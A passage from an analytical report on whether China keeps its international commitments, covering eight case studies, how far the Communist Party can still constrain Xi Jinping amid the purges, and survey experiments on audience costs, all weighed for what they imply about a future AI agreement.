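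Washington did almost nothing about the shortfall for nearly four years. Under the agreement's chapter on disputes, officials consult and the complaining side may then act, with no independent judge. The Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation in October 2025, citing China's "apparent failure to comply" (USTR 2025). The law firm Baker Botts (2025) pointed out that the notice did not mention the dispute chapter. Most of the tariffs imposed before the deal had stayed in place throughout, so China had little to gain by buying more or to lose by buying less.

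### Islands and a city

On the day he made the promise on hacking, Xi also spoke about the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim. China had spent almost two years piling sand on seven of the reefs to make artificial islands. At a White House press conference with Obama, Xi said that China did not intend to pursue militarisation there. This was a spoken statement of intention, and Xi did not define militarisation or say how long the intention would hold.

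Commercial satellites photograph the islands regularly, so outsiders could check this statement more easily than almost any other in the set. By the end of 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington research institute, had published pictures of what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands. In May 2018 American news media, citing intelligence reports, said that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise, a penalty too small to deter a country from keeping three air bases.

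Beijing replies that the islands are Chinese territory, that most of the buildings serve civilian purposes, and that limited defences on its own soil are not militarisation. It adds that American warships sailing close by made the defences necessary. The reply is internally consistent, because Xi called the islands Chinese in the same speech. But if "militarisation" never covered missiles, it is hard to see what Xi promised.

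The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong was a far more formal promise. Britain and China signed it in 1984, ratified it and registered it with the United Nations. China declared that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy after the 1997 handover, and that its way of life, including freedom of speech and assembly, would stay unchanged for fifty years. Hong Kong had a free press, independent courts and thousands of foreign residents, so any breach would be public. But the treaty set up no court to hear complaints, and the joint committee that oversaw the handover dissolved at the start of 2000.

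China's interests changed greatly over that time. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent as large as the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3 per cent by 2020. The city still mattered for finance, but in 2019 hundreds of thousands of people marched against a proposed law allowing extradition to the mainland, and the protests challenged the party's authority. In June 2020 the NPC Standing Committee imposed a national security law without going through the city's legislature. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in that legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and began vetting all candidates.

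Britain declared in March 2021 that China was in continuing breach of the treaty. It opened a route to citizenship for several million Hong Kong residents, and the United States imposed sanctions on some officials. Beijing denies any breach. It says national security was always a matter for the central government, that the Declaration gave Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong after 1997, and that the law restored order. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman had gone further, calling the Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. Despite some earlier disputes, the promise held for a little under half of its fifty years.

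### Inspection, interest or domestic politics?

The table shows how well outsiders could see what China did, what China stood to gain from a breach, and how others responded. The judgements about gain are rough.

| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Gain from a breach | Response others threatened or made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first use, 1964 | Only once it happened | Low so far | Nuclear retaliation | Kept |
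| Test ban, 1996 | Yes for large tests, doubtful for small | Moderate, perhaps rising | American tests | No large test; small ones in dispute |
| Civil nuclear safeguards, 1989 | Yes, at the plants inspected | Low | Report to the United Nations | Kept |
| WTO rulings, 2001 | Yes | Moderate | Authorised tariffs | Mostly kept, often late |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | In part | High | Sanctions, indictments | Kept for a time, then broken, according to Washington |
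| Spratly Islands, 2015 | Yes | High | Almost none | Broken, though Beijing disputes the word |
| Trade purchases, 2020 | Yes | Moderate | Almost none until 2025 | Target missed by about two-fifths |
| Hong Kong, 1984 | Yes | High after 2019 | Sanctions on officials | Broken, according to London |

Inspection does not explain the pattern by itself. Outsiders could easily see what happened on the islands, in the trade figures and in Hong Kong, yet China broke or missed all three promises. The promise it has kept longest is no first use, which nobody can check. Chayes and Chayes argued that a high chance of discovery deters a state even without sanctions, because discovery reduces what it can hope to gain. That works for a state that needs secrecy to profit, but an air base in the Spratlys is just as useful when everyone knows about it. Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what happens after detection,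 and Downs and colleagues answer that openness matters mostly because of the reaction it provokes.

The two promises of September 2015 are the nearest thing here to an experiment, because the same leader made them to the same president on the same day. The promise about the islands was much easier to check, but no one had attached a penalty to breaking it, and China began arming the islands soon afterwards. Washington had threatened sanctions over hacking, and the hacking stayed low for a year or more. The comparison is imperfect, since the decline in hacking began before the promise and the islands involved sovereignty. It still favours the explanation by interests, provided those interests include avoiding foreign penalties.

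A well-known weakness of that explanation is that after any breach, someone can find an interest that it served. Evidence for the interest therefore has to come from somewhere other than the breach. Hong Kong's shrinking share of China's economy and the protests of 2019 were public knowledge before the security law. China had nearly finished a runway in the Spratlys when Xi spoke at the White House. Reports of sanctions preceded the understanding on hacking. In these cases an observer who knew only the interests could have guessed the outcome, or at least its direction. The same observer might have been wrong about the trade purchases, because China's state companies could have bought more soya beans and gas to please Washington at little cost.

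The effect of domestic politics is harder to separate from that of China's growing power. China broke or fell short of its promises on hacking, the islands, purchases and Hong Kong under Xi, who has made himself far more powerful than his two predecessors. If party elites restrain leaders, this could be evidence that the restraint has weakened. But China's share of the world economy also nearly doubled between 2010 and 2020, from about 9 to 17 per cent, and a stronger state has less to lose by offending others. Five of the eight promises were already in force under Hu Jintao, when China's power grew quickly under a more collective leadership. China broadly kept them, so growing power alone evidently did not make it break its word. But three of the five, on no first use, safeguards and WTO rulings, have survived under Xi too, and the promise on Hong Kong broke down only after the protests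 of 2019.

Domestic politics clearly influenced what China's leaders wanted. Few officials would have lost out from the arming of the islands or the security law, and many would have thought any retreat disgraceful. But there is no public sign in any of the eight cases that a colleague, court or delegate objected to a breach because China had given its word. Party elites may have objected in private, but if so, they did not prevent the breaches.

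Interests therefore explain most of the pattern and much of the inspection. China let the IAEA into civil plants where it had little to hide, and stopped publishing plutonium figures when it may have had more to hide. It still refuses any talks that could limit its nuclear forces, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are far larger. In 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington in protest at arms sales to Taiwan (Lebanon24 2026, relaying an analysis from the magazine *Responsible Statecraft*). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to discuss together how to reduce nuclear risks. This was new for Beijing, but the three set no timetable and did not commit to negotiating limits.

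There are smaller signs that China might accept more inspection. CNN reports that Chinese officials were the first to suggest, in 2026, that each side visit the other's nuclear laboratories, and that the idea was still informal in October. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says the United States has proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments to settle the dispute over small tests. The United States is also trying to detect more without China's consent. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives underground, partly to learn to recognise low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

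### How far inspection can replace domestic critics

In a democracy, reporters and opposition politicians may discover a breach, make it hard to deny, and then punish the leader for it. In China, foreign inspectors can do the first two but not the third, so another government has to be willing to act on what they find. The WTO comes closest to a complete substitute, since its members monitor one another, its panels rule on disputes and the winner may retaliate. China has complied with it more regularly than with the understandings that depended on Washington's willingness to respond. Governments that want a promise kept could therefore decide in advance how to respond to a breach, so that they do not have to find the will to act each time.

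Inspection also has to cover sites that a country does not declare. The IAEA confirms that particular plants in China are not being misused, but it does not look for plants that China left off the list. That is good enough for power reactors, because whatever limits exist on China's weapons do not depend on these inspections. An AI agreement that let each side list its own data centres would have the same gap, and it would matter much more because the agreement's limits would depend on inspection.

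The test ban suggests how an agreement can work despite imperfect detection. With the earlier penalty of 12 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 1.2, which deters only cheating that would gain less than 1.2. This may be roughly the case for very small nuclear tests. They are hard to detect, but according to the 2012 report, those under 100 tonnes help mainly with safety and simple weapons. Large tests, which would help most, are almost certain to be detected. The ban works tolerably well because the violations that are easiest to hide are also worth the least. It would work worse if small tests became more useful, and the American accusation, if true, suggests that China thinks this has happened.

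### What eight cases cannot show

The eight cases cannot be used to estimate how often China keeps its word, because they were chosen to include successes, failures and disputes. Three are understandings with the United States, two of them reached on the same afternoon, so they are not really separate pieces of evidence. The set also leaves out the 1990s, when Jiang Zemin shared power with a group of senior colleagues and Washington repeatedly accused China of selling missile technology after promising restraint. Those cases would count against the idea that broken promises began with Xi.

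The set also has no comparison group. To learn whether China's form of government matters, one would need a similar list for democracies that were equally powerful, faced the same temptations and had made equally demanding promises. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes how realism's dominance pushed research on compliance aside for decades after the Second World War, and the evidence is still thin for such an old question. The alliance studies compare many more countries, but they cover only one kind of promise.

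Selection is also a problem here, because the table omits the many promises that China has declined to make, including any limit on the number of its warheads. These refusals may count in China's favour, since a government that refuses what it does not mean to do is easier to believe when it agrees. But they also leave the table with almost no deep promises. The test ban comes nearest to a limit on a technology that China's leaders thought important for their security, and they signed it after finishing their tests. None of the eight promises required China to give up a capability that it still wanted and that its leaders expected to decide the balance of power.

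The record also leaves out any secret breaches. The safeguards agreement and the promise of no large tests appear to have been kept because nobody has found a violation. For large tests, that is strong evidence of compliance because the instruments are good. It is weaker evidence for anything inspectors were never allowed to visit.

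## Can the party leadership still constrain Xi Jinping?

No colleague publicly stopped a Chinese leader from breaking his word in any of those eight cases, and it is unclear whether any colleague could now stop Xi Jinping. Much of the case for believing Beijing depends on whether one could, because Weeks's evidence favours single-party regimes over personalist ones, and on her account China could now be either. Most scholars would have classed China under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, as a single-party regime.

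### The rules and habits after Mao

Mao Zedong ruled until he died in 1976, and his successors tried to prevent anyone from ruling that way again. Deng Xiaoping blamed the disasters of the period on the "over-concentration of power" rather than on Mao personally. Shirk (2018) recounts in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, retirement ages and regular party meetings, and handed much of the work of government to the State Council.

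Written rules gave most officials five-year terms, allowed them no more than two terms in one post and three at the same rank, and set a retirement age that depended on rank. The 1982 state constitution also limited the president to two terms. But no written rule limited how long the general secretary or Politburo members could serve, or set an age at which they had to leave.

Custom filled the gap, and leaders bent the customs to suit themselves. In 1997 Jiang Zemin removed a rival, Qiao Shi, by making 70 the retirement age for Politburo members, then exempted himself although he was 71. In 2002 the party lowered the age to 68, which forced out the popular Li Ruihuan.

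Succession also followed custom. Hu joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 1992 and became general secretary in 2002. Xi joined in 2007 and took over in 2012. Shirk writes that Jiang, when he made way for Hu, was the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or being removed in a coup. Under Hu, each member of the Standing Committee ran his own field of policy, and the general secretary was only first among equals. In 2007 and 2012 the Central Committee held straw polls on candidates for the top posts. The results were secret and only advisory, but many people believe Xi became Hu's heir because he did better than Li Keqiang in the first poll.

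| Rule or habit | Before Xi | Under Xi |
|---|---|---|
| The state president serves two terms at most | Written in the constitution | The NPC deleted the limit in March 2018, and Xi began a third term in 2023 |
| The general secretary leaves after two terms | Unwritten; Hu left after ten years | Xi took a third term in October 2022 |
| Politburo members retire at 68 | Unwritten; in use from 2002 | Applied in 2017; in 2022 Zhang Youxia, 72, and Wang Yi, 69, received seats, while Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left at 67 |
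| An heir joins the Standing Committee at least five years early | Unwritten; both Hu and Xi did so | No heir in 2017 or 2022 |
| The Central Committee holds straw polls on top posts | Done in 2007 and 2012 | Interviews replaced the polls in 2017 |
| Standing Committee members share out policy | Normal under Hu | Xi chaired eight of the party's central policy groups by 2018 |
| Nobody prosecutes past or present Standing Committee members | A tacit understanding after the trials that followed Mao's death | A court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, a former member, to life in prison in 2015 |
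| The party holds a congress every five years | Written in the party constitution | Still observed |

The 2017 party congress broke fewer conventions than some observers had feared. The retirement age applied even to Xi's close ally Wang Qishan, and the new Standing Committee included two men linked to Jiang and two linked to Hu. But Xi replaced the straw polls on candidates with interviews, 57 of which he conducted himself. Xinhua, the state news agency, said that canvassing and bribery had spoiled the polls. The change meant that officials had to give their opinions of the candidates to their superiors, and some had to give them to Xi in person.

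The end of the presidential term limit drew the most attention abroad, although the president has few duties. Xi's power comes from his posts as general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which never had a written term limit. Hu's advisers had hoped Hu would write one for the general secretary, but he never did, so Xi broke no written rule by taking a third term as general secretary in 2022. The amendment mattered mostly because it showed other officials what Xi intended. In The Diplomat's *Carl Minzner on China's Post-Reform Era* (2018), the legal scholar Carl Minzner interpreted the legislature's vote of 2,970 to zero to give Xi a second term as president in the same way. He thought many senior people were very uneasy about the changes but had understood that the time for debate was over.

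### Who has fallen since 2022

Xi purged many officials in his first term, including men he accused of plotting to seize power. Several of them had been powerful before he took over. Since 2022 he has purged people who rose under him. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, relaying the BBC, puts the number of Central Committee members removed at 35 in his first term, 5 in his second and 51 so far in his third. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates that the party has expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members. In The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, he notes that these members had joined the committee or kept their seats in 2022, after ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign.

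The armed forces have lost the most. Zhang Shengmin, the only officer left beside Xi on the Central Military Commission, has spent his career enforcing discipline rather than commanding troops. He Weidong, a vice-chairman, was expelled from the party in October 2025. Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, whose father fought beside Xi's father in the civil war, came under investigation in January 2026 and was expelled in September. *China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads* (2026) reports that analysts found the charge that he had formed factions unusually explicit. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann 2026) cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, of more than 100 senior officers caught up in the purge since 2022.

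The party has also acted against civilian leaders. Ma Xingrui, a former party secretary of Xinjiang, lost his party membership in July 2026. On 24 November the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, who was the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to fall.

The Central Committee's fifth plenum, or full meeting, confirmed 33 expulsions in October 2026. Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members chosen in 2022 attended, compared with 315 a year earlier and 364 in July 2024. People's Daily's official *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports unanimous praise for the party's self-discipline under Xi. Chen Gang reads the expulsions as proof that the whole party endorses the campaign. Perhaps it does, but any member who disagreed would have had good reason to hide it after so many colleagues had disappeared.

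Beijing describes all this as a fight against corruption, and the corruption is real. Under Hu, generals sold promotions and ministers took bribes on a large scale. Chong Ja Ian, a researcher quoted by Antena 3, thinks the campaign now depends more on how secure Xi feels than on how much corruption remains. Whatever the motive, there is no sign that other leaders protected the men removed, and that matters more for judging whether they can constrain Xi.

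### Lost institutions, or institutions that never worked

Shirk argues that China had a real, if shallow, system of collective leadership, and that Xi turned it back into personal rule. Her best evidence is that the party changed leaders twice without violence, which other communist parties had rarely done. Seats on the Central Committee also became attached to particular jobs, such as provincial party secretary, so the main parts of the state were regularly represented. Provincial officials held about 45 per cent of the seats, and Beijing often struggled to carry out financial policies they disliked.

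Shirk gives several reasons why this system failed to stop Xi. Deng had refused to give the courts or the legislature power over the party, so only the party could enforce its rules on its leader. That was the job of the Central Committee, which chooses the top leaders, but those leaders appoint the committee's members to their posts. Shirk compares the committee to the college of cardinals, which elects the pope, but cardinals keep their votes until they are 80, while the general secretary can end a committee member's career at any time. The committee also met only seven times between 2012 and 2017.

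Other causes were political. After the protests of 1989 nearly brought down the government, Deng gave Jiang the top posts in the party, the state and the army, and Hu and Xi later held all three. Shared leadership worked badly under Hu. Leaders avoided questioning one another, corruption grew, and Bo Xilai, a Politburo member, campaigned almost openly for a higher post. By 2012 many senior officials wanted a stronger leader, so they had reason to go along with Xi at first.

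The political scientist Joseph Fewsmith thinks scholars had exaggerated all along how much the institutions mattered. His *Balances, Norms and Institutions* reviews the four leaders since 1978 and concludes that informal balances of power mattered much more than institutions, and that each leader's efforts to place his protégés in key posts mattered more still. Jiang's change to the retirement age, which he made to remove a rival, fits this account well. Deng's career fits it even better, since he was never general secretary, yet he and other party elders forced out two men who were, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. On this view, Hu Jintao shared power because Jiang had left his own people all around him. Xi faced no such balance for long, because Jiang was old and Hu stayed out of his way.

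Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) explains why there was so little resistance. Late in life, Mao filled high offices with people who could not threaten him. Some were inexperienced radicals. Others were veterans of an army whose commander had broken with him in the 1930s, and Mao could use that past against them whenever he chose. Shih argues that the revolutionary elders who followed Mao also preferred successors with narrow networks of support, because such men would not challenge them. This worked until the elders died or grew too old to intervene. After that, an ambitious general secretary faced colleagues whom earlier leaders had picked partly for their weakness.

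Shirk, like Fewsmith, says that the rules were too weakly established to stop a determined leader. They differ mainly about what could follow Xi. Shirk thinks the party might return to collective leadership, since officials remember Deng's warnings and value rules that protect them. If Fewsmith and Shih are right, Xi's successors would share power only if several of them happened to be about equally strong. In that case, colleagues would restrain a Chinese leader at some times and not at others, and a foreign government might not be able to tell when.

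### The case that the party still constrains him

Some scholars doubt that a strong leader must mean a weak party. In Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright stressed in March 2018 that Xi had risen through an old party with its own established practices. Research suggests that such a party resists takeover better than one the leader founded himself. Xi's senior officials were loyal to him, but they had also risen through the party, which still considered competence in promotions. In The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*, Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute makes a related point about the recent purges. She thinks Xi is mainly building a disciplined system that can keep to his priorities under later leaders.

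The best evidence for this reading comes from a tax on homes that Xi wanted to extend in 2021, partly to reduce inequality. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that October that officials had objected and that the planned trial had shrunk from about 30 cities to about 10. The following March the finance ministry said that conditions were not right for extending the trial that year. Housing prices were falling by then, which was a good reason for delay, but many officials also owned several flats. The case suggests that officials can slow a policy that hurts them without challenging Xi.

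This kind of constraint would do little to make a promise to foreigners more credible. Officials who carry out orders slowly can weaken any of Xi's decisions, including a decision to limit AI. To hold him to a limit he no longer wanted, they would have to resist him much more openly.

Xi's supporters could reply that he is better able than Hu to carry out a promise, since local officials who ignore orders from Beijing now face investigation. This is an advantage, because a government must control its own companies and laboratories to keep an agreement about them. But fear of investigation may also lead officials to hide bad news, and a leader who does not hear it could break an agreement without knowing.

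### Who controls careers, and who controls the police

Weeks expected a leader who controls appointments to be hard to remove, because his officials would probably lose their posts if he fell. Xi nearly has this control. Nine of the fifteen newcomers to the Politburo in 2017 were his friends or former colleagues, and in 2022 the four new members of its Standing Committee were all men analysts regard as his associates. If the charges against Zhang Youxia are true, Xi has sometimes misjudged the loyalty of people he promoted, but he also had the power to dismiss them.

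The purges do give officials a new reason to want Xi gone. In the earlier example, an official who owed his career to the leader always lay low, because that was worth 1 to him, while a successful removal was worth 0 and a failed one −17. Now suppose that even a loyal official has a one-in-five chance of losing 10 in a purge. Lying low is then worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and he would be willing to move against the leader if he were at least 93 per cent sure that his colleague would join him. Shirk likewise argues that the more autocratically a leader behaves, the more likely his colleagues are to try to bring him down, though she accepts that their odds of success may be low. She also cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that insiders removed two-thirds of the authoritarian rulers who were overthrown between 1946 and 2008.

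Whether officials could be that certain depends largely on the security services. Khrushchev fell partly because the KGB did not warn him, and Xi has made a similar failure less likely. The People's Armed Police, which deals with unrest, used to answer to both the State Council and the Central Military Commission. It now answers only to the commission, which Xi chairs. The party's discipline investigators have worked closely with him since 2012. The one officer left on the commission with him also comes from discipline work, and plotters would find no other serving general there to approach.

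Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright noted in 2018 that Xi had no security force of his own like Vladimir Putin's National Guard, and that every armed body he commanded belonged to the party. This may constrain him little in ordinary times, but it could matter a great deal if he fell ill, because a Chinese leader's guards can change sides quickly. Less than a month after Mao died, the head of his bodyguard helped arrest Mao's widow and her allies.

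### What outsiders can see

China does worst on the visibility condition: foreign governments must be able to see that the leader's colleagues could remove him. The party last removed a general secretary in 1989. The two retirements since then show that leaders once accepted limits, but not that the party could have forced them out.

Outsiders also misread what little they see. In mid-2025 rumours spread abroad that Zhang Youxia had sidelined Xi and was running the country, but within a few months Zhang was under investigation. The Politburo may discuss Xi's position in private, but a constraint cannot reassure foreigners who do not know about it. Public criticism mostly comes from people outside the country. *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a letter that a Chinese entrepreneur wrote from Tokyo, urging Xi not to take a fourth term.

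Outsiders can clearly see the removals of officials below Xi, which suggest that officials cannot rely on rules. Joseph Torigian, a historian of the party, says in KPBS's *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026) that the fallen Politburo members looked on paper like people Xi would value, and that observers could easily find reasons for each removal afterwards. This unpredictability undermines what Gehlbach and Keefer called an institutionalised ruling party. Officials can still learn how the leader treats their colleagues, since the party announces expulsions, but they cannot tell what behaviour would keep them safe.

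### Measures of personal rule

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built an index of personal rule from eight yes-or-no questions about a dictator, which a statistical model combines into a score between 0 and 1. The scores in their book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) end in 2010, when Hu was in power, so Xi has no score. In their 2018 article, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright answered some of the questions for Xi in prose and concluded that he was moving towards personalist dictatorship but had not yet reached it. The right-hand column below is a rough, unofficial update based on public events.

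| Question | Their view in March 2018 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does he personally control the security services? | Largely, through appointments | Five of seven members of the military commission have fallen |
| Does high office depend on loyalty to him? | Yes | The charges against Zhang Youxia included disloyalty |
| Does he choose the party's executive committee? | Largely | His associates took all four open Standing Committee seats in 2022 |
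| Does that committee merely approve his decisions? | Not stated | No public sign that it has overruled him, but it meets in secret |
| Did he create the party that supports him? | No | No |
| Does he promote officers for loyalty? | Not stated | Probably |
| Does he jail or kill officers without a fair trial? | Not stated | Trials of senior officers are closed, and the courts answer to the party |
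| Does he have an armed force loyal to him alone? | No | No known force of this kind |

On this count China would now have six probable yes answers and two noes, which suggests that Xi has moved closer to the line since 2018, and he may have crossed it. The score is not simply 0.75, because the model gives the questions different weights. The two noes concern how he came to power and what kind of guards he has, and neither would help a colleague stop him from breaking an agreement.

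The Person of the Leader index from V-Dem, a research project in Sweden that rates governments, rates how far a government portrays its leader as extraordinary. Jadeja (2022), in *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping*, reports that China's score was very high under Mao, fell a long way after him and came close to his level again in 2017. Such propaganda often goes with personal power, but colleagues who praise a leader extravagantly can still outvote him. The measures that Blattman and colleagues compared agreed poorly with one another, so no single score can show how far Xi rules alone.

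### A leader with no rival and no end date

Chinese state media argue that Xi's dominance makes him reliable. Commentaries before the October plenum called his authority the most fundamental guarantee of political stability and policy continuity. The argument has some merit. In the earlier example, an agreement that divided the two American parties had a one-in-eight chance of lasting twelve years. An agreement that depended on Xi would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting as long if he had a 5 per cent chance each year of dying, losing power or changing his mind.

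A leader who expects to stay also has more to lose by cheating. Suppose an agreement brings a leader a benefit of 2 for each year he stays in office, while breaking it brings 10 at once and ends those benefits. An elected leader with three years left would give up only 6, so he cheats unless his party or the voters stop him. A dictator with a 90 per cent chance of staying in power each year can expect 18 in future benefits, so he keeps his word. The economist Mancur Olson argued similarly in 1993 that a ruler who expects to last will tax people lightly enough that they go on producing.

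The argument weakens as the leader ages, and Xi is 73. If a leader's yearly chance of remaining in office falls to 80 per cent, the expected future benefits fall to 8, and he gains more by cheating. If advanced AI raised the gain from cheating to 40, his yearly chance of remaining in office would have to exceed 95 per cent for the agreement to hold. A party can outlast its leader, so its members have reason to care about benefits that he will not live to enjoy, but that matters only if they can influence what he does. This may be why Gehlbach and Keefer found that investment was linked to the ruling party's age but not significantly to the leader's time in office.

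A long tenure also does not stop a leader from changing his mind. At the party congress of October 2022, Xi defended his policy of stamping out every outbreak of COVID-19. The government dropped most of the policy on 7 December, after protests in several cities and with the virus spreading anyway. The change was probably overdue, but a government that can abandon its leader's best-known policy within eight weeks could leave an AI agreement as fast. An elected president could also openly leave an agreement quickly, but he would usually face public criticism at home.

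The greatest risk comes when the leader dies. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright write that the more personal a regime becomes, the less likely it is to survive its leader's departure. A struggle to succeed Xi could also bring in a leader with different supporters, a change that Leeds and colleagues linked to broken alliances in non-democracies.

### What the congress of 2027 would show

Analysts widely expect the congress to give Xi a fourth term as general secretary, which would last until 2032, when he will be 79. Foreign governments would therefore learn little if he gets one. They would learn much more if he retired, though he might go on directing policy from behind the scenes, as Deng did.

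They could learn more from how Xi treats his colleagues. Under the old retirement age of 68, five of the six other members of the Politburo Standing Committee would have to leave, and only Ding Xuexiang, who will be 65, could stay. If Xi keeps some of the five and drops others, he will be using the retirement age to choose favourites. If all five leave, he will have followed a rule from Hu's time, but he could fill their seats with younger people who owe their positions to him. VOA's *China investigates Shanghai Party chief in latest blow to political elite* reports that Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute expects Xi to seek such people and expects more purges beforehand.

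The membership of the military commission is another sign. Appointing several experienced commanders with careers and followings of their own would suggest that Xi again needs the support of other powerful men, while appointing more discipline officers would suggest that he does not. The October plenum has already promoted one discipline officer, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo, the first such promotion between congresses since 1994, according to Reuters, cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Xi Jinping*.

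An heir would be the clearest evidence that the party can plan beyond Xi. Foreigners could recognize one by three signs: being young enough to serve two terms after 2032, a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee, and the vice-chairmanship of the military commission, a post Hu received in 1999 and Xi in 2010. Without an heir, any promise Xi made on AI would have to survive an unplanned succession.

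Chen Jining, who is 62, might have been a candidate to succeed Xi, since he held a post from which Jiang, Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, had all risen to the top. Yang Jianli, an exiled critic of the party, told VOA that anyone who looks like a successor may become a target. Tatlow and Feng think that Chen's fall and the coming congress may be connected, but they say nobody outside knows why he fell. Even an heir with the right posts might not last. Sun Zhengcai, whom many saw as a future leader, lost his job three months before the 2017 congress and is now serving a life sentence.

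## Would anyone in China punish a broken promise of restraint?

Even if Xi's colleagues could still remove him, they would not do so over a broken AI agreement unless they objected to his breaking it. They might not object, because breaking a promise of restraint may leave the country stronger. Most evidence on audience costs comes from a different situation, in which leaders make threats and don't carry them out.

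Evidence that an audience punishes empty threats does not show that it would punish a broken promise of restraint, because it may also judge the result. Suppose an audience marks a leader down by 4 points whenever he goes back on his word. If he threatens a neighbour and retreats, the audience may also see a national loss worth 3 points, which leaves him 7 points down. If he promises not to build a powerful AI system and then builds it, he still loses 4 points, but the audience may think the system is worth 6 points to China, which leaves him 2 points ahead.

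### Breaking a promise to stay out of a war

The closest test of this difference comes from the United States. In 2014 Levy, McKoy and colleagues gave 2,226 Americans a story in which one country invades another (*Backing Out or Backing In?*). In some versions the president threatened to send troops, and in others he said the United States would stay out. He then either sent troops or did not. Levy and colleagues compared approval among people who read about the same final decision, so any gap came from whether the president had kept his word.

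| What the president did | Approved | Approved when he made the same decision and kept his word | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 51% | −22 |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | 41% | 53% | −12 |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% | 51% | +14 |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops, citing new information | 51% | 53% | −2 (may be chance) |

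The Americans punished a broken promise of restraint, but only about half as much as an empty threat. The punishment almost disappeared when the president said that new information had shown the war to be in the country's interest and that military experts agreed. A government that openly broke an AI agreement would almost certainly give a similar reason, such as cheating by the other side.

Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons the penalty for sending troops after promising to stay out was smaller. People were more likely to assume that a president who changed his mind in this direction had learned something new. They may also have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". A written agreement with a fixed term would leave less room for that interpretation.

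Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), an unreviewed preprint, reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment. Americans again disapproved of empty threats, but they were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out. In both experiments the broken promise led to a war, which most people see as costly. A broken promise about AI might lead to cheaper goods or a stronger army, so voters could be even more forgiving.

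### How Chinese respondents judge broken promises

Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, put similar questions to 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. The respondents were volunteers from an online research firm's panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. The most detailed account of the work is the preprint, Li (2018), *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*.

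The first two waves, with 3,261 people, copied the American experiment by Michael Tomz that Weeks had cited. Everyone read that one foreign country had invaded another. A fifth then read that the Chinese government had stayed out. The others read that it had either threatened the invader, moved its forces or used them, and later backed down.

Among Chinese respondents, an empty verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 points compared with staying out, against 16 in Tomz's American sample. Americans disapproved more strongly the further their president had gone before retreating, by up to 32 points when soldiers had died. But Chinese disapproval rose by only 7 or 8 points when China had displayed or used force without losing anyone, and by 13 when Chinese soldiers had died. Li and Chen think the public may have been giving the government credit for showing its strength, even though the show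 of strength achieved nothing. If so, people would probably also give it some credit for a new AI system that worked, even if building the system broke a promise of restraint.

The third wave, with 2,114 people, tested reactions to a broken promise. In the scenario, the United Nations was sending peacekeepers to a war zone, and China either took no part, promised troops and sent them, promised troops and never sent them, or sent them and withdrew them midway. The mission failed in every version. Disapproval was no higher when China kept its promise than when it took no part, but it was 7 points higher when China never sent the promised troops and 10 points higher when it withdrew them.

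Li and Chen found that Chinese people dislike both broken promises and empty threats. But the promise in their experiment was to do something, and China broke it by doing less than it had said. A government that broke an AI agreement would be doing more than it had said, and might gain from it. The experiment did not test whether people still mind a broken promise when their own country benefits.

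Among those who disapproved of the broken promise and explained why in writing, 62 per cent mentioned damage to China's international reputation or credibility. A secret breach would do no such damage until foreigners discovered it. When Li and Chen asked everyone in the third wave whether countries must keep their promises, 78 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said it depended on the situation and 5 per cent put the national interest first. The 78 per cent is encouraging, but respondents had no particular promise in mind and gave up nothing by agreeing. One of those who disagreed wrote that promises mean nothing to powerful countries, and that the United States had broken its own and was still strong.

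Backing down raised disapproval by about 6 points among party members and 11 among non-members. The gap could be due to chance, since only 161 party members read the version in which China stayed out. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people inside the party judge backing down more harshly. The party also has about 100 million members, so the views of ordinary members are a poor guide to those of the Politburo.

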